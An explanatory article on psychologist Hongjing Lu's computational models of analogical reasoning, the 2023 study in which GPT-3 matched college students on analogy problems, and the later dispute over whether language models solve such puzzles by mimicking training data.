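# Hongjing Lu on whether large language models reason like humans

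## Lu's account of human reasoning before GPT-3

Hongjing Lu is a professor of psychology and statistics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who builds mathematical models of how people see, learn and reason. Lu's curriculum vitae (2024) lists two degrees in mechatronic engineering from the Beijing Institute of Technology, a 2005 UCLA doctorate in cognitive psychology, and joint papers from 2006 onward with Keith Holyoak, a UCLA psychologist who works on analogy. Lu was senior author of a 2023 study in which OpenAI's language model GPT-3 matched or beat college students on many analogy problems. By then Lu and Holyoak had spent more than a decade on a theory of how people solve such problems, which gave little reason to expect that result.

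Analogical reasoning means solving or understanding something new by matching its relations to those of something familiar. A relation is how two things are connected, such as "opposite of" or "causes". "Hammer hits nail" is analogous to "meteor hits planet" because the same relation holds in both, though a hammer looks nothing like a meteor. Psychologists call working out which elements correspond "mapping". Here, the hammer maps to the meteor and the nail to the planet. A higher-order relation connects other relations. If the hammer hitting the nail causes the nail to enter the wall, "causes" is a higher-order relation because it connects "hits" and "enters".

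A large language model (LLM), such as GPT-3, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Zero-shot problem solving means solving a type of problem without training on it or seeing worked examples in the prompt. People do something similar when they take an intelligence test with only instructions.

On the UCLA faculty page, Lu writes that people often draw the right conclusions from sparse, ambiguous and noisy data, and attributes this to two principles. First, people rely on "generic priors", tacit general assumptions about how the world works, which guide what they learn from the data. (In Bayesian statistics, Lu's main tool, a prior is a probability one assigns before seeing the evidence.) Second, people can build and manipulate structured representations, which are organised around distinct roles, such as cause and effect,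 or the separate joints of a moving body.

### Learning relations from word vectors

To solve the analogy hot : cold :: love : hate, a person first has to work out the relation, because it isn't given. Most earlier computer models of analogy skipped that step. Their builders entered the relations by hand, so they could unintentionally supply whatever the matching procedure needed.

Lu and Holyoak's alternative was a model called Bayesian Analogy with Relational Transformations (BART), which learns relations from examples. The first version, which Lu, Chen and Holyoak published in 2012, handled only comparisons such as "larger" and "smarter". *Emergence of analogy from relation learning* (Lu, Wu and Holyoak, 2019) extended it to 79 abstract relations, including kinds of similarity, contrast and category membership.

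Lu's account starts with word vectors from Word2vec, a neural network that learns from a large body of text (here, Google News articles) to predict which words occur near each other. Each word's vector is a list of 300 numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar vectors. The vectors don't label the relations between words, but subtracting one vector from another captures some of them. For example, the difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman". But "love" and "hate" differ in the numbers that carry emotion, and "rich" and "poor" in the numbers that carry wealth, so the two differences may not be similar even though both pairs are opposites.

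BART solves this problem in three stages. It first ranks the differences between the two words by size and adds a copy of the features, reordered by that rank, to the pair's description. Large differences then appear in the same positions for every pair, whichever features they involve. Next, a regression selects the features that best separate examples of the relation from non-examples, 127 on average. Finally, a Bayesian regression estimates a weight for each of those features. It starts by assuming that a relation is a contrast, so the initial weight on a feature of the second word is the negative of the weight on the same feature of the first.

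The model reflects both of Lu's principles. The contrast assumption is a prior, and because the weights for the two words stay separate, the learned relation has two distinct roles. The model can therefore turn "category of" into "instance of" by swapping the weights, with no new examples. When the researchers removed the prior, performance on an analogy test dropped by roughly 20%.

BART learned each relation from about 20 positive and 70 negative examples. Its output correlated at .81 with human ratings of how typical each word pair was of its relation, compared with .34 for plain Word2vec. Given how consistent the human ratings were, the highest possible correlation was about .83. Some of BART's lead over Word2vec may come from the study's design, since the positive training examples were the most typical pairs and the test included them.

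The analogy test is cleaner, because 94% of its word pairs were new to the model. It has 80 two-choice problems, such as whether insect : bee goes with fish : halibut or with fish : water. BART got 84% right, the same as the 57 people tested. Word2vec got 69%, and guessing would give 50%. BART still did worse than people on opposites, and the test covered only four broad types of relation, all close to ones in BART's training. Lu and colleagues described the method as combining "big data" (the text behind the word vectors) with "small data" (the handful of labelled examples). They suggested that human relational reasoning arguably depends on both.

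### Probabilistic analogical mapping

The format of a four-term analogy problem supplies the mapping by pairing the first word with the third and the second with the fourth. In most analogies, the reasoner has to find the correspondences. Lu, Ichien and Holyoak (2022) built a model of this process, called PAM, in *Probabilistic Analogical Mapping With Semantic Relation Networks*.

PAM turns each side of an analogy into a network. Each node is a concept, represented by its Word2vec vector. Each edge is the relation between two concepts, represented by a vector from an enlarged version of BART. This vector contains the probability that each of 270 relations holds between the two words, and the probability that the first word fills that relation's first role. PAM then searches for the mapping that makes the two networks most alike.

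Write m(i,k) for the probability that concept i in the familiar network maps to concept k in the new one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a whole mapping m, given the two networks, is proportional to P(networks | m) × P(m). In slightly simplified notation, the first factor is:

log P(networks | m) = Σ m(i,k) · m(j,l) · S(ij, kl) + α · Σ m(i,k) · S(i, k)

S stands for similarity, adjusted so that distinctive resemblances count for more than common ones. The first sum grows when i maps to k, j maps to l, and the relation between i and j resembles the relation between k and l. The second sum rewards mapping a concept to one with a similar meaning, and α sets how much that matters. The other factor is the prior:

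P(m) = exp[ (1/β) · Σ m(i,k) · log m(i,k) ]

The sum inside the brackets is zero when every m is 0 or 1, and negative when the probabilities are spread out. The prior therefore favors decisive mappings, by an amount that depends on β. The probabilities for each concept must also add up to one in both directions, so a decisive mapping is one-to-one. This prior is generic in Lu's sense because it concerns analogies in general and contains nothing about any particular subject. PAM begins with every match equally probable and adjusts the values over 500 rounds.

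Suppose the task is to map weapon : gun : rifle onto the words dog, beagle and mammal, given in scrambled order. Taken alone, weapon : gun fits mammal : dog and fits dog : beagle just as well, since each is a category followed by a member. Only the full set of relations settles the matter. As a toy version of the first sum, score 1 for each relation that matches and 0 for each that comes out backwards:

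| weapon maps to | gun maps to | rifle maps to | Relations that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| mammal | dog | beagle | 3 |
| mammal | beagle | dog | 2 |
| dog | mammal | beagle | 2 |
| dog | beagle | mammal | 1 |
| beagle | mammal | dog | 1 |
| beagle | dog | mammal | 0 |

The correct answer ranks first, and the two next-best answers both misplace "gun", so people should make the most errors on the middle word. PAM, which uses graded similarities, makes the same prediction. People did make more errors on the middle word than on the first, but the difference between the middle and last words was not statistically significant.

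Those data come from an online experiment. Lu and colleagues recruited 1,329 people and excluded 49 who reported being distracted. Each person solved only two problems, so that nobody could learn the pattern through practice. One problem used category triplets like those above, and the other used triplets of a part, an object and a location, such as engine : car : garage. People mapped all three words correctly in 74% of the category problems and 79% of the part-object-location problems, compared with 83% and 89% for PAM. When the researchers replaced BART's relations with simple Word2vec differences, PAM did far worse.

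The researchers thought uneven effort among the online participants might explain why the model outperformed them. They had also set α to 0.1 because that value gave the highest accuracy. This tuning probably helped the model, and the participants had no such advantage.

PAM also handled longer and more distant analogies, such as mapping the solar system onto the atom. It matched 85% of the words correctly across 20 of these, close to the 88% that people had reached in an earlier experiment by Turney. None of the word pairs had appeared in BART's training. A version that used only word meanings, without relations, still got 77%. Relations therefore helped, but much of PAM's accuracy came from word vectors learned by predicting text.

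PAM still needed a person to help prepare the input when it worked with stories, and it stops at the mapping without drawing the inference that usually makes an analogy useful. It also lacks higher-order relations, which many psychologists thought were essential to mapping. PAM nevertheless reproduced the broad pattern of one classic experiment with children, and Lu and colleagues took this as a sign that some of the evidence for higher-order relations might have another explanation.

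### Networks trained on the problems themselves

A rival approach, popular in AI research, was to train a deep neural network on analogy problems without using explicit relations. In *Two Computational Approaches to Visual Analogy* (2023), Ichien, Liu and colleagues, with Lu as last author, compared the two approaches using pictures of cars. Each problem showed a car, a region of that car, and a second car of a different type. The task was to choose which of four pictures had the same relation to the second car as the region had to the first. The 128 problems varied in whether the two cars faced the same way, whether the region was a natural part (such as a door) or a piece that cut across parts, and whether the region was visible in the picture of the whole car.

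Seventy-nine people each solved 32 of the problems, with no practice on cars and no feedback. They answered 61% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. All three variations affected accuracy, which was 65% when the cars faced the same way and 56% when they did not, 64% for natural parts and 58% for pieces, and 63% for visible regions and 59% for hidden ones.

The researchers built a set of 30,000 car analogies to train two standard deep networks, a Siamese Network and a Relation Network. Their own part-based comparison model learned to label parts and recognise car types from 30,000 car images, without training on any analogies. It then solved each problem by subtraction, picking the answer for which the difference between whole and region was most like the difference in the first pair.

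| | Overall accuracy | Average deviation from human accuracy across problem types |
|---|---|---|
| People | .61 | |
| Part-based comparison model | .61 | .07 |
| Relation Network | .56 | .23 |
| Siamese Network | .38 | .17 |

Only the part-based model reproduced all three human effects. The Relation Network's overall score looks respectable, but it gave exactly the same answers when the researchers removed the pictures of the whole cars and left only the regions. It had learned to pick the region that looked most like the one in the first pair, which requires no analogy. Ichien and colleagues concluded from this that matching human accuracy on a test is not enough to show that a model works the way people do. Researchers also have to vary the problems and see whether the model succeeds and fails where people do.

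In a second experiment, 42 people placed markers on one car at the spots corresponding to markers on another. When the cars faced the same way, the part-based model placed its markers within about 20 pixels of the average human placement at every setting the researchers tried. The Relation Network came no closer than about 37 pixels, and the Siamese Network no closer than about 66.

The part-based model may have had a head start, since its training included labels for car parts. The researchers partly tested this by giving its output to the Relation Network in place of raw pixels. The network stopped using the shortcut, but its overall accuracy did not rise, so better input alone does not explain the difference. Still, the comparison covered only two particular networks and one kind of object, cars, which the part-based model was built to handle.

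### What this implied for a network trained on text

Lu, Ichien and Holyoak (2021) had posted the mapping paper, under the same title, in March of that year, before the GPT-3 study. They called networks trained directly on analogies "quite implausible if interpreted as psychological models". One training set contained 1.42 million problems, while a person taking the same kind of test gets a page of instructions. Even modest changes in content also reduced the networks' performance to well below that of humans. They tentatively attributed this to the networks' lack of explicit representations of relations.

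A network that only predicts text differs in that it isn't trained on one type of analogy. But by Lu's two principles it still looked poorly equipped, because its designers give it no preference for one-to-one mappings and no separate store of relations with roles. Word2vec, itself a text predictor, had scored .69 on simple verbal analogies, and reaching .84 had taken BART's labelled examples. It was natural to expect a larger text predictor to know a great deal about words but reason poorly about relations, especially in new kinds of problems.

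Some of the group's own evidence pointed the other way. PAM had mapped 77% of the long problems correctly using word meanings alone, and the group had argued in its 2019 paper that core features of intelligence can emerge from fairly simple computations when the meanings they operate on are rich enough. In the car study, published in September 2023 after the GPT-3 results were available, Ichien and colleagues acknowledged that LLMs acquire representations that can support complex analogical reasoning. They limited their objection to networks trained on a single type of problem.

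## The GPT-3 study of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) posted the first version of *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which compared GPT-3 with people. Taylor Webb, then a postdoctoral researcher at UCLA, ran the experiments and analysed the results. All three planned the work and wrote the paper. The final version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), appeared online under the same title in *Nature Human Behaviour* the following July, with larger tests and more human data.

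"GPT-3" here means text-davinci-003, the newest version when the researchers began. OpenAI first trained the underlying network, which has 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to predict the next token in more than 400 billion tokens of text. It then trained the network on computer code and on responding to prompts. The last stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes the model more likely to produce responses with high predicted ratings.

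The researchers used "emergent" to mean that GPT-3 could solve analogy problems although nobody had directly trained it to. They did not mean that the ability appears suddenly once a model reaches a certain size.

### Digit Matrices

Psychologists often measure the ability to reason about new problems with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing picture in a three-by-three grid of shapes. GPT-3 could not process images, so Webb and colleagues built a version out of digits. This problem follows the same rules as one of their examples:

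```
[6 1 4]  [3 1 8]  [9 1 2]
[3 7 2]  [9 7 4]  [6 7 8]
[9 5 8]  [6 5 2]  [  ?  ]
```

Each position in the cell follows its own rule. The middle digit stays the same along each row, so the missing one is 5. The left-hand digits in every row are 6, 3 and 9 in some order, and the bottom row is missing the 3. The right-hand digits are 4, 8 and 2, and the bottom row is missing the 4, so the answer is 3 5 4. Other problems used progressions (such as 3, 5, 7) or logical rules. Under the OR rule, for example, the middle cell might contain every digit found in the left or right cell.

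Forty UCLA undergraduates each attempted 32 problems, one of every subtype, after reading instructions and seeing one easy example. The researchers excluded three other students who got nearly everything wrong. GPT-3 received 40 versions of each subtype, with no instructions or examples. Its prompt was the grid, ending in an open bracket for the model to continue. In a multiple-choice round with eight options, the researchers counted the option GPT-3 gave the highest probability as its choice.

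GPT-3 beat the student average on every type of problem, in both formats. Holly Ober reported in UCLA's press release *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student* that GPT-3 scored 80% and the students just below 60%. The students' scores varied widely, though, and the best students solved every problem.

The digit format made the task easier in one respect, because the digits were already sorted into slots. Someone taking Raven's test has to pick out the shapes and notice that, say, colour and number vary separately. Webb and colleagues acknowledged that the format gave GPT-3 "pseudo-symbolic inputs". Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, praised the study but told Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren’t people*, "Solving digit matrices does not equate to solving Raven's problems."

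The researchers defended their approach by arguing that people make errors at similar rates on the two tests, which suggests that both draw on the same core reasoning. They compared their students with 80 people who had solved picture problems in an earlier study. But people see shapes almost without effort, so removing the need to see them may matter little for people and a great deal for a machine. In Lu's account, building a structured representation is a large part of human reasoning, and the test designers had already done some of that.

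### Letter strings and verbal analogies

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? The usual answer is i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Douglas Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed such puzzles to test whether a program can reinterpret a problem when its first interpretation doesn't fit. With i i j j k k l l, for instance, the rule has to apply to the last pair of letters, giving i i j j k k m m.

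Mitchell had tried an earlier version of GPT-3 on these puzzles in 2020 and found that it could not reliably solve even the basic ones. In the preprint, Webb and colleagues reported perfect scores for the newer version on four of six problem types. They attributed the difference mainly to the newer model, and partly to their bracketed format and their opening line, "Let's try to complete the pattern". Without the brackets and the opening line, the newer version still reliably solved three of the six types.

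For the final paper, they wrote a much larger set of puzzles and gave 28 of them to each of 57 UCLA undergraduates. GPT-3 again did better than the students overall, mostly because of its higher accuracy on the simplest puzzles, where the change carries over without reinterpretation. It also did well when ordinary concepts replaced the letters, as in a b c → a b d, cold cool warm → cold cool hot. Its accuracy fell when the researchers removed the opening line or wrote each puzzle as a sentence, but stayed within one standard deviation of the human average.

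The verbal analogies came from existing tests. One was the 80-problem test on which BART, the group's own model of relation learning, had equalled 57 people in 2019. GPT-3 matched or exceeded the same people's scores in all four categories of relation. (The paper describes these people in one place as online workers with at least a high-school education and in another as UCLA undergraduates, so "college students" may not be the right label for this comparison.)

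GPT-3 also matched or beat people on an older set of 200 problems, and it beat the estimated average of high-school students on 374 questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. On 120 problems that other researchers had given to 241 students at Wayne State University, it scored slightly lower than the students. Both GPT-3 and the students did worse on analogies when the two word pairs came from distant subjects.

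Holyoak told Ober that the group's own psychological model "was still the best at doing analogy problems" until Webb tried the new GPT-3 in December 2022. GPT-3 had caught up with that model without being trained on labelled examples of relations or designed around them.

### Stories

GPT-3 did clearly worse than people only on story analogies, where the right answer depended on higher-order relations. In one of the 18 source stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of hers, and he promises in gratitude never to shoot at hawks again. Test-takers then chose which of two other stories was the better analogy.

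In the "far" version, both stories were about a country called Zerdia that makes advanced computers. In one, a neighbour's badly aimed attack fails, Zerdia offers to sell it computers, and the neighbour promises peace. In the other, Zerdia sells the computers first, in return for a promise of peace, and the neighbour attacks anyway. The two stories share much the same events, but only the first has the same pattern of causes as the hawk story. In the "near" version, the characters were an eagle and a sportsman, so the stories also resembled the hawk story on the surface.

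Fifty-four UCLA undergraduates took this test, and 15 chose correctly every time. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were about 0.37 times the students'. It did better than chance on the near stories, but its result on the far ones was not statistically significant. With 36 comparisons in each condition, the reported probabilities correspond to 27 correct answers on near stories and 24 on far ones, where guessing would give 18. GPT-3 therefore showed some sensitivity to causal structure, but it was much less reliable than the students.

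### Using an analogy to solve a problem

Finding an analogy is usually a step toward another goal, so the researchers also tried GPT-3 on two classic problem-solving experiments. These were demonstrations that consisted of a few transcripts, without scores.

In the radiation problem, a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Few people think of this unaided, but in 1980 Mary Gick and Holyoak showed that more do after reading about a general who captures a fortress. A whole army on one road would set off the mines, so the general sends small groups of soldiers down many mined roads.

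Given the tumour problem alone, GPT-3 suggested placing a radioactive source in or near the tumour, which is a real treatment but doesn't use the rays in the problem. After reading the general's story, it gave the intended solution and correctly matched the general to the doctor, the army to the rays and the dictator in the fortress to the tumour. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, it went back to its original answer. When they hinted that one of the stories might help, it gave the intended solution again. People in the original experiments had shown the same pattern.

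GPT-3 did worse on the gumball problem, in which the task is to move gumballs from a nearby bowl to one out of reach, using items such as a walking cane, a sheet of posterboard, a cardboard tube and string. Children who have heard a story about a genie pulling a distant bottle closer with a magic staff tend to pull the far bowl closer with the cane. After the same story, GPT-3's solution was to cut the tube in half, make a rope from strips of posterboard and tug on the cane so that the gumballs would somehow travel through the tube. After a different story, in which the genie rolls up a magic carpet to make a tube, GPT-3's solution was close to the children's, which was to roll up the posterboard, but it included some pointless steps.

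GPT-3 could still match most elements of the genie's story to the gumball task. Webb and colleagues concluded that its weakness was probably physical reasoning, not mapping. That is plausible, but the children had the real objects in front of them, and a few transcripts aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. GPT-3 also matched the magic staff to "the rope and walking cane", which was partly wrong.

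GPT-3 may also have seen some of the problems in training, because the matrices and letter puzzles were new but the verbal problems and stories were not. When the researchers gave GPT-3 parts of these older materials to complete, they found no sign that it had memorised them. GPT-3 could give the year and journal of the 1980 radiation study, and Webb and colleagues advised caution about its result on that problem. It also solved the radiation problem after being given less well-known stories about repairing a lightbulb with converging beams. After publication, the main dispute was over whether even new puzzles might be similar enough to the training data for GPT-3 to solve them by mimicry.

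### Comparing errors as well as scores

A model can score well using the wrong process, as the Relation Network did in the group's study of car pictures, where it ignored the whole car. Webb and colleagues therefore also tested whether GPT-3 struggled with the same problems as people. The correlation between GPT-3's accuracy and the students' was 0.39 across the 32 subtypes of matrix problem and 0.7 across 41 subtypes of letter puzzle. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in accuracy that GPT-3 and the students have in common, which is about 15% for the matrices and about half for the letter puzzles.

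The same features also made matrix problems harder for both. The numbers below show how far each feature reduced the odds of a correct answer, where 1 would mean no effect:

| Feature | Students | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-rule problem includes a progression | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Each extra distinct rule in a three-rule problem | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Matching digits in a logic problem are out of line | 0.52 | 0.06 |

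In a first-person account in The Psychologist, a British magazine, the team described GPT-3 as "one of the gang" and said that whatever made problems hard for people had a "comparable impact" on it. The table supports this only in part, because the effects run in the same direction but are much larger for GPT-3. Odds exaggerate changes when accuracy is close to 100%, so the columns are not exactly comparable, but putting the digits out of line seems to have hurt GPT-3 far more than it hurt the students.

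Problem order also affected both GPT-3 and people. In another experiment, 47 students and GPT-3 worked through matrix problems from easy to hard, and both then did well even with five rules at once. Both did worse on simple progressions, which came right after problems where each row contained the same three digits. Given rows of 3 5 7, then 1 3 5, then 5 7 and a blank, someone still expecting the same digits in each row might answer 3 instead of the correct answer, 9.

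The preprint reports a similar result for letters. If a b c becomes a b d, then k j i can become k j h, which continues the backward sequence, or k j j, which moves the last letter forward. GPT-3 answered k j h on 10 of 17 problems, but on only 5 of 17 after a puzzle that encouraged moving letters forward. In an earlier study by another researcher, the share of people choosing k j h fell from 36% to 12%. On that first puzzle, though, GPT-3's most common answer was not the one most people gave.

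Some of this overlap would appear in almost any solver. If a program gets each digit right 90% of the time, it will get a three-digit answer right only 73% of the time, however it finds the digits. The effects of order are stronger evidence, because the problem stays the same while what came before it changes. But a system that continues whatever pattern it has just seen would show them too, and one trained on human writing might pick up human habits without human processes. Similar errors count against any method that would tend to fail on different problems, but many other methods could still produce them. The correlations also cover only which problems GPT-3 got wrong, not whether its wrong answers matched people's.

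### Two explanations

Webb and colleagues offered two explanations for GPT-3's success and did not choose between them. One is that its large and varied training data forced it to develop mechanisms like those behind human analogy. They pointed to two features of the transformer, the type of network that GPT-3 is. Its central operation is called self-attention. For each token i, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query q, a key k and a value v, and then combines information from the tokens so far (leaving out a scaling constant):

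weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_n exp(q_i · k_n)

output(i) = Σ_j weight(i, j) · v_j

The product q_i · k_j is large when one token's query resembles another's key, so the network constantly makes similarity comparisons, as does PAM, the group's model of mapping. Because the keys and values are separate, the network can also find a token by one property and retrieve a different property. In a matrix problem, it could in principle look up "whatever is in the right-hand slot", regardless of the digit there. Cognitive scientists call attaching changeable contents to a fixed role "variable binding", and many consider it essential to abstract reasoning.

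This shows that a transformer has suitable parts, not that GPT-3 uses them to represent and map relations. The researchers noted in the preprint that older transformers such as GPT-2 and BERT did poorly on verbal analogies. The design is therefore not sufficient by itself.

The other explanation is that GPT-3 reasons in a fundamentally different way. People have limited computing power, so they break a hard matrix problem into smaller ones and solve those separately. GPT-3 might be large enough to solve the whole problem in parallel. The researchers allowed it only ten tokens for a matrix answer, which fits this idea because it left no room for written working. However, a network with many layers could still carry out steps internally. PAM also evaluates many possible matches at once, so parallel processing alone would not make GPT-3 inconsistent with Lu's account of human mapping. Ober reported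 that the team would need access to GPT-3's inner workings to decide the question.

Webb and colleagues were more certain about several differences between GPT-3 and people. GPT-3 had no memory for particular episodes, so it could not recall a useful precedent from its past, and it could not apply the general's story to a new problem once the story was no longer in its prompt. It also understood the physical world poorly. Because it had received orders of magnitude more language than any person hears or reads, it cannot serve as a model of how children acquire analogical reasoning.

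GPT-3 doesn't show how analogical reasoning evolved either. Human writing is full of analogies, so a system that learns to predict it probably has to handle them, but nothing suggests that the system would reason by analogy without human text to learn from. The researchers therefore called GPT-3's ability "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence". In the preprint, they added that this approach may be enough to "achieve" human-like reasoning abilities, but they changed the word to "approximate" in the final paper.

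### Training and scale

The study contains little evidence about the effect of model size, though it has often been used as evidence of what larger models can do. The researchers tested the original GPT-3 base model and three versions that OpenAI had built from it by further training. Text-davinci-003 did best overall. The version trained on extra computer code did well on matrices and letter puzzles, which resemble code, but scored close to chance on verbal analogies, where the original model did relatively well.

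In the preprint, Webb and colleagues had said that training with human feedback was probably critical. After comparing all four versions of the model, they concluded that several factors had contributed. They also suggested that training on prompts might have made the model's existing abilities easier to measure.

The only evidence from a new generation of models was a preliminary test of GPT-4 on the stories alone. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the near stories and better than chance on the far ones. The researchers predicted from this that further scaling would probably make models more sensitive to causal relations. However, the reported probability for the far stories corresponds to 27 correct answers out of 36, only three more than GPT-3. OpenAI had also published very little about how GPT-4 was built, so the researchers could not separate the effect of size from that of other changes.

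### Lu's comments on the results

Lu's public comments on the study are brief. "Language learning models are just trying to do word prediction", Lu told Ober, "so we're surprised they can do reasoning." Lu was also surprised that GPT-3 did about as well as people and "made similar mistakes as well", and said that the technology had taken a big jump in two years. In these comments, Lu describes what the model does as reasoning but doesn't say whether it reasons the way people do.

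Holyoak told Ober that GPT-3 "might be kind of thinking like a human" or might be something entirely new. Webb stressed GPT-3's "major limitations" to Ober and told Heaven that its success had "completely upended everything I would have predicted".

Apart from the press release, there is little public record of Lu speaking about language models. The seminar site World Wide (2021) lists a recorded talk by Lu from June 2021, but it is about PAM. Webb was the speaker at the Santa Fe Institute (2023) seminar on the GPT-3 study, which Mitchell hosted. Lu continued the research by leading a Microsoft-funded project from March 2024 to June 2025, according to Lu's curriculum vitae. The project's purpose was to evaluate and improve analogical, compositional and physical reasoning in large general-purpose models.

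## The dispute over training-data mimicry, 2023 to 2025

A model can answer a question it has never seen if its training data contained enough similar ones. The English alphabet appears in order all over the web, and the GPT-3 team acknowledged during peer review that a number of webpages discuss letter-string puzzles. GPT-3 may therefore have answered i j k m by producing text close to its training data, without working out any relation. Critics call this explanation "approximate retrieval", a phrase they took from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati.

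In *Response*, a commentary on the GPT-3 study first posted in August 2023, Damian Hodel and Jevin West of the University of Washington argued that people may publish fewer solutions to problems they find hard, which would leave a text predictor weak on those problems too (Hodel and West, 2024). If they are right, showing that GPT-3 and students struggled with the same problems does little to rule out mimicry, and neither does writing new puzzles in a familiar format. They also denied that beating or losing to people is evidence about reasoning at all. Adults outscore children on such tests, but nobody concludes that children can't reason.

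The critics' main tool was the counterfactual task, a familiar task altered so that it is unlikely to resemble training data. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. One of their tasks was arithmetic in base 9, where 5 + 6 gives 12 (one nine plus two). A model that relies on familiar sums rather than a general method for addition should do worse in base 9 than in base 10. GPT-4 and the other models scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, but Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied at least partly on procedures that don't transfer. A drop in accuracy could also mean that the altered task is harder for anyone, so the critics of the GPT-3 study tested people as well.

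### Reordered alphabets

Suppose an alphabet has ten letters, in the order x l k w b f z t n j. If x l k w changes to x l k b, what should f z t n change to? The last letter moved one place along the list, from w to b, so the answer is f z t j.

The relation is the same as in a b c d → a b c e, but nobody knows this alphabet by heart. The solver has to find w and b in the list, notice they are neighbours, then find n and read the letter after it. Some puzzles use a gap of two, so k w b f changes to k w b t. The puzzle therefore tests whether the solver can find positions in a list as well as see an analogy.

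Hodel and West shuffled all 26 letters and gave 121 undergraduates 18 problems each. Six problems used the ordinary alphabet, six added a gap of two, and six combined that gap with the shuffled alphabet. The students did about equally well on all three sets. On the last set, GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% for four of the six types of problem. It held up only when the task was to remove a repeated letter or to sort letters, where the question already contains every letter of the answer.

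Hodel and West also tested GPT-3 on the new alphabet without the wider gap, to check that it could handle the alphabet at all. It kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on all but one type of problem, which they considered sufficient. That threshold is low, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from using the new alphabet.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, who had already questioned the digit matrices, chose a more gradual design in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). They created 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and two more made of symbols. They gave 14 problems to each of 136 people recruited online. People's accuracy stayed roughly level as the alphabets became stranger, while the models' accuracy fell, most sharply with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4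 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People were also generally ahead on the ordinary alphabet, partly because these participants did better than the UCLA students in the original study.

Lewis and Mitchell then sorted samples of the wrong answers by hand, which the GPT-3 study had not done. Some wrong answers follow a different but valid rule. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, someone might change i j k l to i j k e, using the rule "replace the last letter with e". Such answers made up 39% of people's errors, 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. GPT-3 may have done worst on the same problems as people, but its errors were usually different.

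### Other analogies and younger solvers

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) extended the tests to matrices and stories in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, later published under the narrower title *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*. In the original digit matrices, the blank was always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position, and in a separate test replaced the digits with symbols. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 by then.

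| | Original matrices | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The retrieval explanation does not easily account for the symbol results. The models did almost as well on grids of arbitrary symbols as on grids of digits, although the symbol grids look less like ordinary text. Their performance fell sharply when the blank was moved. GPT-4 could identify the blank's location in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so it had not misread the format. The drop may have occurred because a text predictor can simply continue the pattern when the blank is at the end, but has to work backwards from what follows when the blank is in the middle.

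GPT-4's accuracy on the story analogies depended on the order of the options. It chose correctly in all 18 problems when the right story came first, but in only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% either way, below GPT-4's overall 86%. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded the correct stories so that they no longer matched the source story sentence by sentence, GPT-4 fell to 72% and people to 70%. With only 18 stories, the difference between those two declines could easily be due to chance.

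People also did worse when letter puzzles required an extra step, such as applying the change to a longer string or to doubled letters. Their accuracy across all the alphabets fell from 75% to 36%. GPT-3 scored 33%, though its score excludes the symbol versions. On letter strings, people clearly outperformed GPT-3 only in the simplest puzzles.

Children can solve those simple puzzles. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, including Mitchell (2024), gave 62 adults, about 40 children aged seven to nine, and four language models five puzzles in each of three alphabets. One alphabet was Greek, which was unfamiliar to the children, and another was a list of keyboard symbols, which was new to everyone.

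| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models matched or beat the children with the Latin alphabet, but all four did worse than the children with symbols. The researchers limited each answer to ten tokens, so the models couldn't work anything out in writing.

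### The reply from Webb, Holyoak and Lu

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered the first two critiques jointly in a preprint posted in April 2024. A revised version, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus in May 2025. They argued that the shuffled alphabet requires converting letters into positions, which depends on counting, and that language models are known to count badly. GPT-4 might therefore identify the analogy but fail at the counting.

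To test this, they used Hodel and West's alphabet and a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one example from the preprint, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter's position, counting from zero, without being told to use code or positions. The first string became 12, 13, 14, 15 and the second 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 gave the rule (move the last letter two places), then applied it with code and answered k w b t.

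Without code, GPT-4 got 21.7% of the problems right. With code, its accuracy did not differ detectably from that of 196 people recruited online (p = 0.92). When Webb and colleagues told the code-running version not to use code, its accuracy fell to 22.5%, so code was responsible for the improvement. Plain GPT-4 did a little better when asked to reason step by step, but still scored well below people.

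They also tested GPT-4's counting directly by asking it how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. The distances ranged from −2 to 2, and GPT-4 was right 10.8% of the time. Guessing at random within that range would be right at least 20% of the time.

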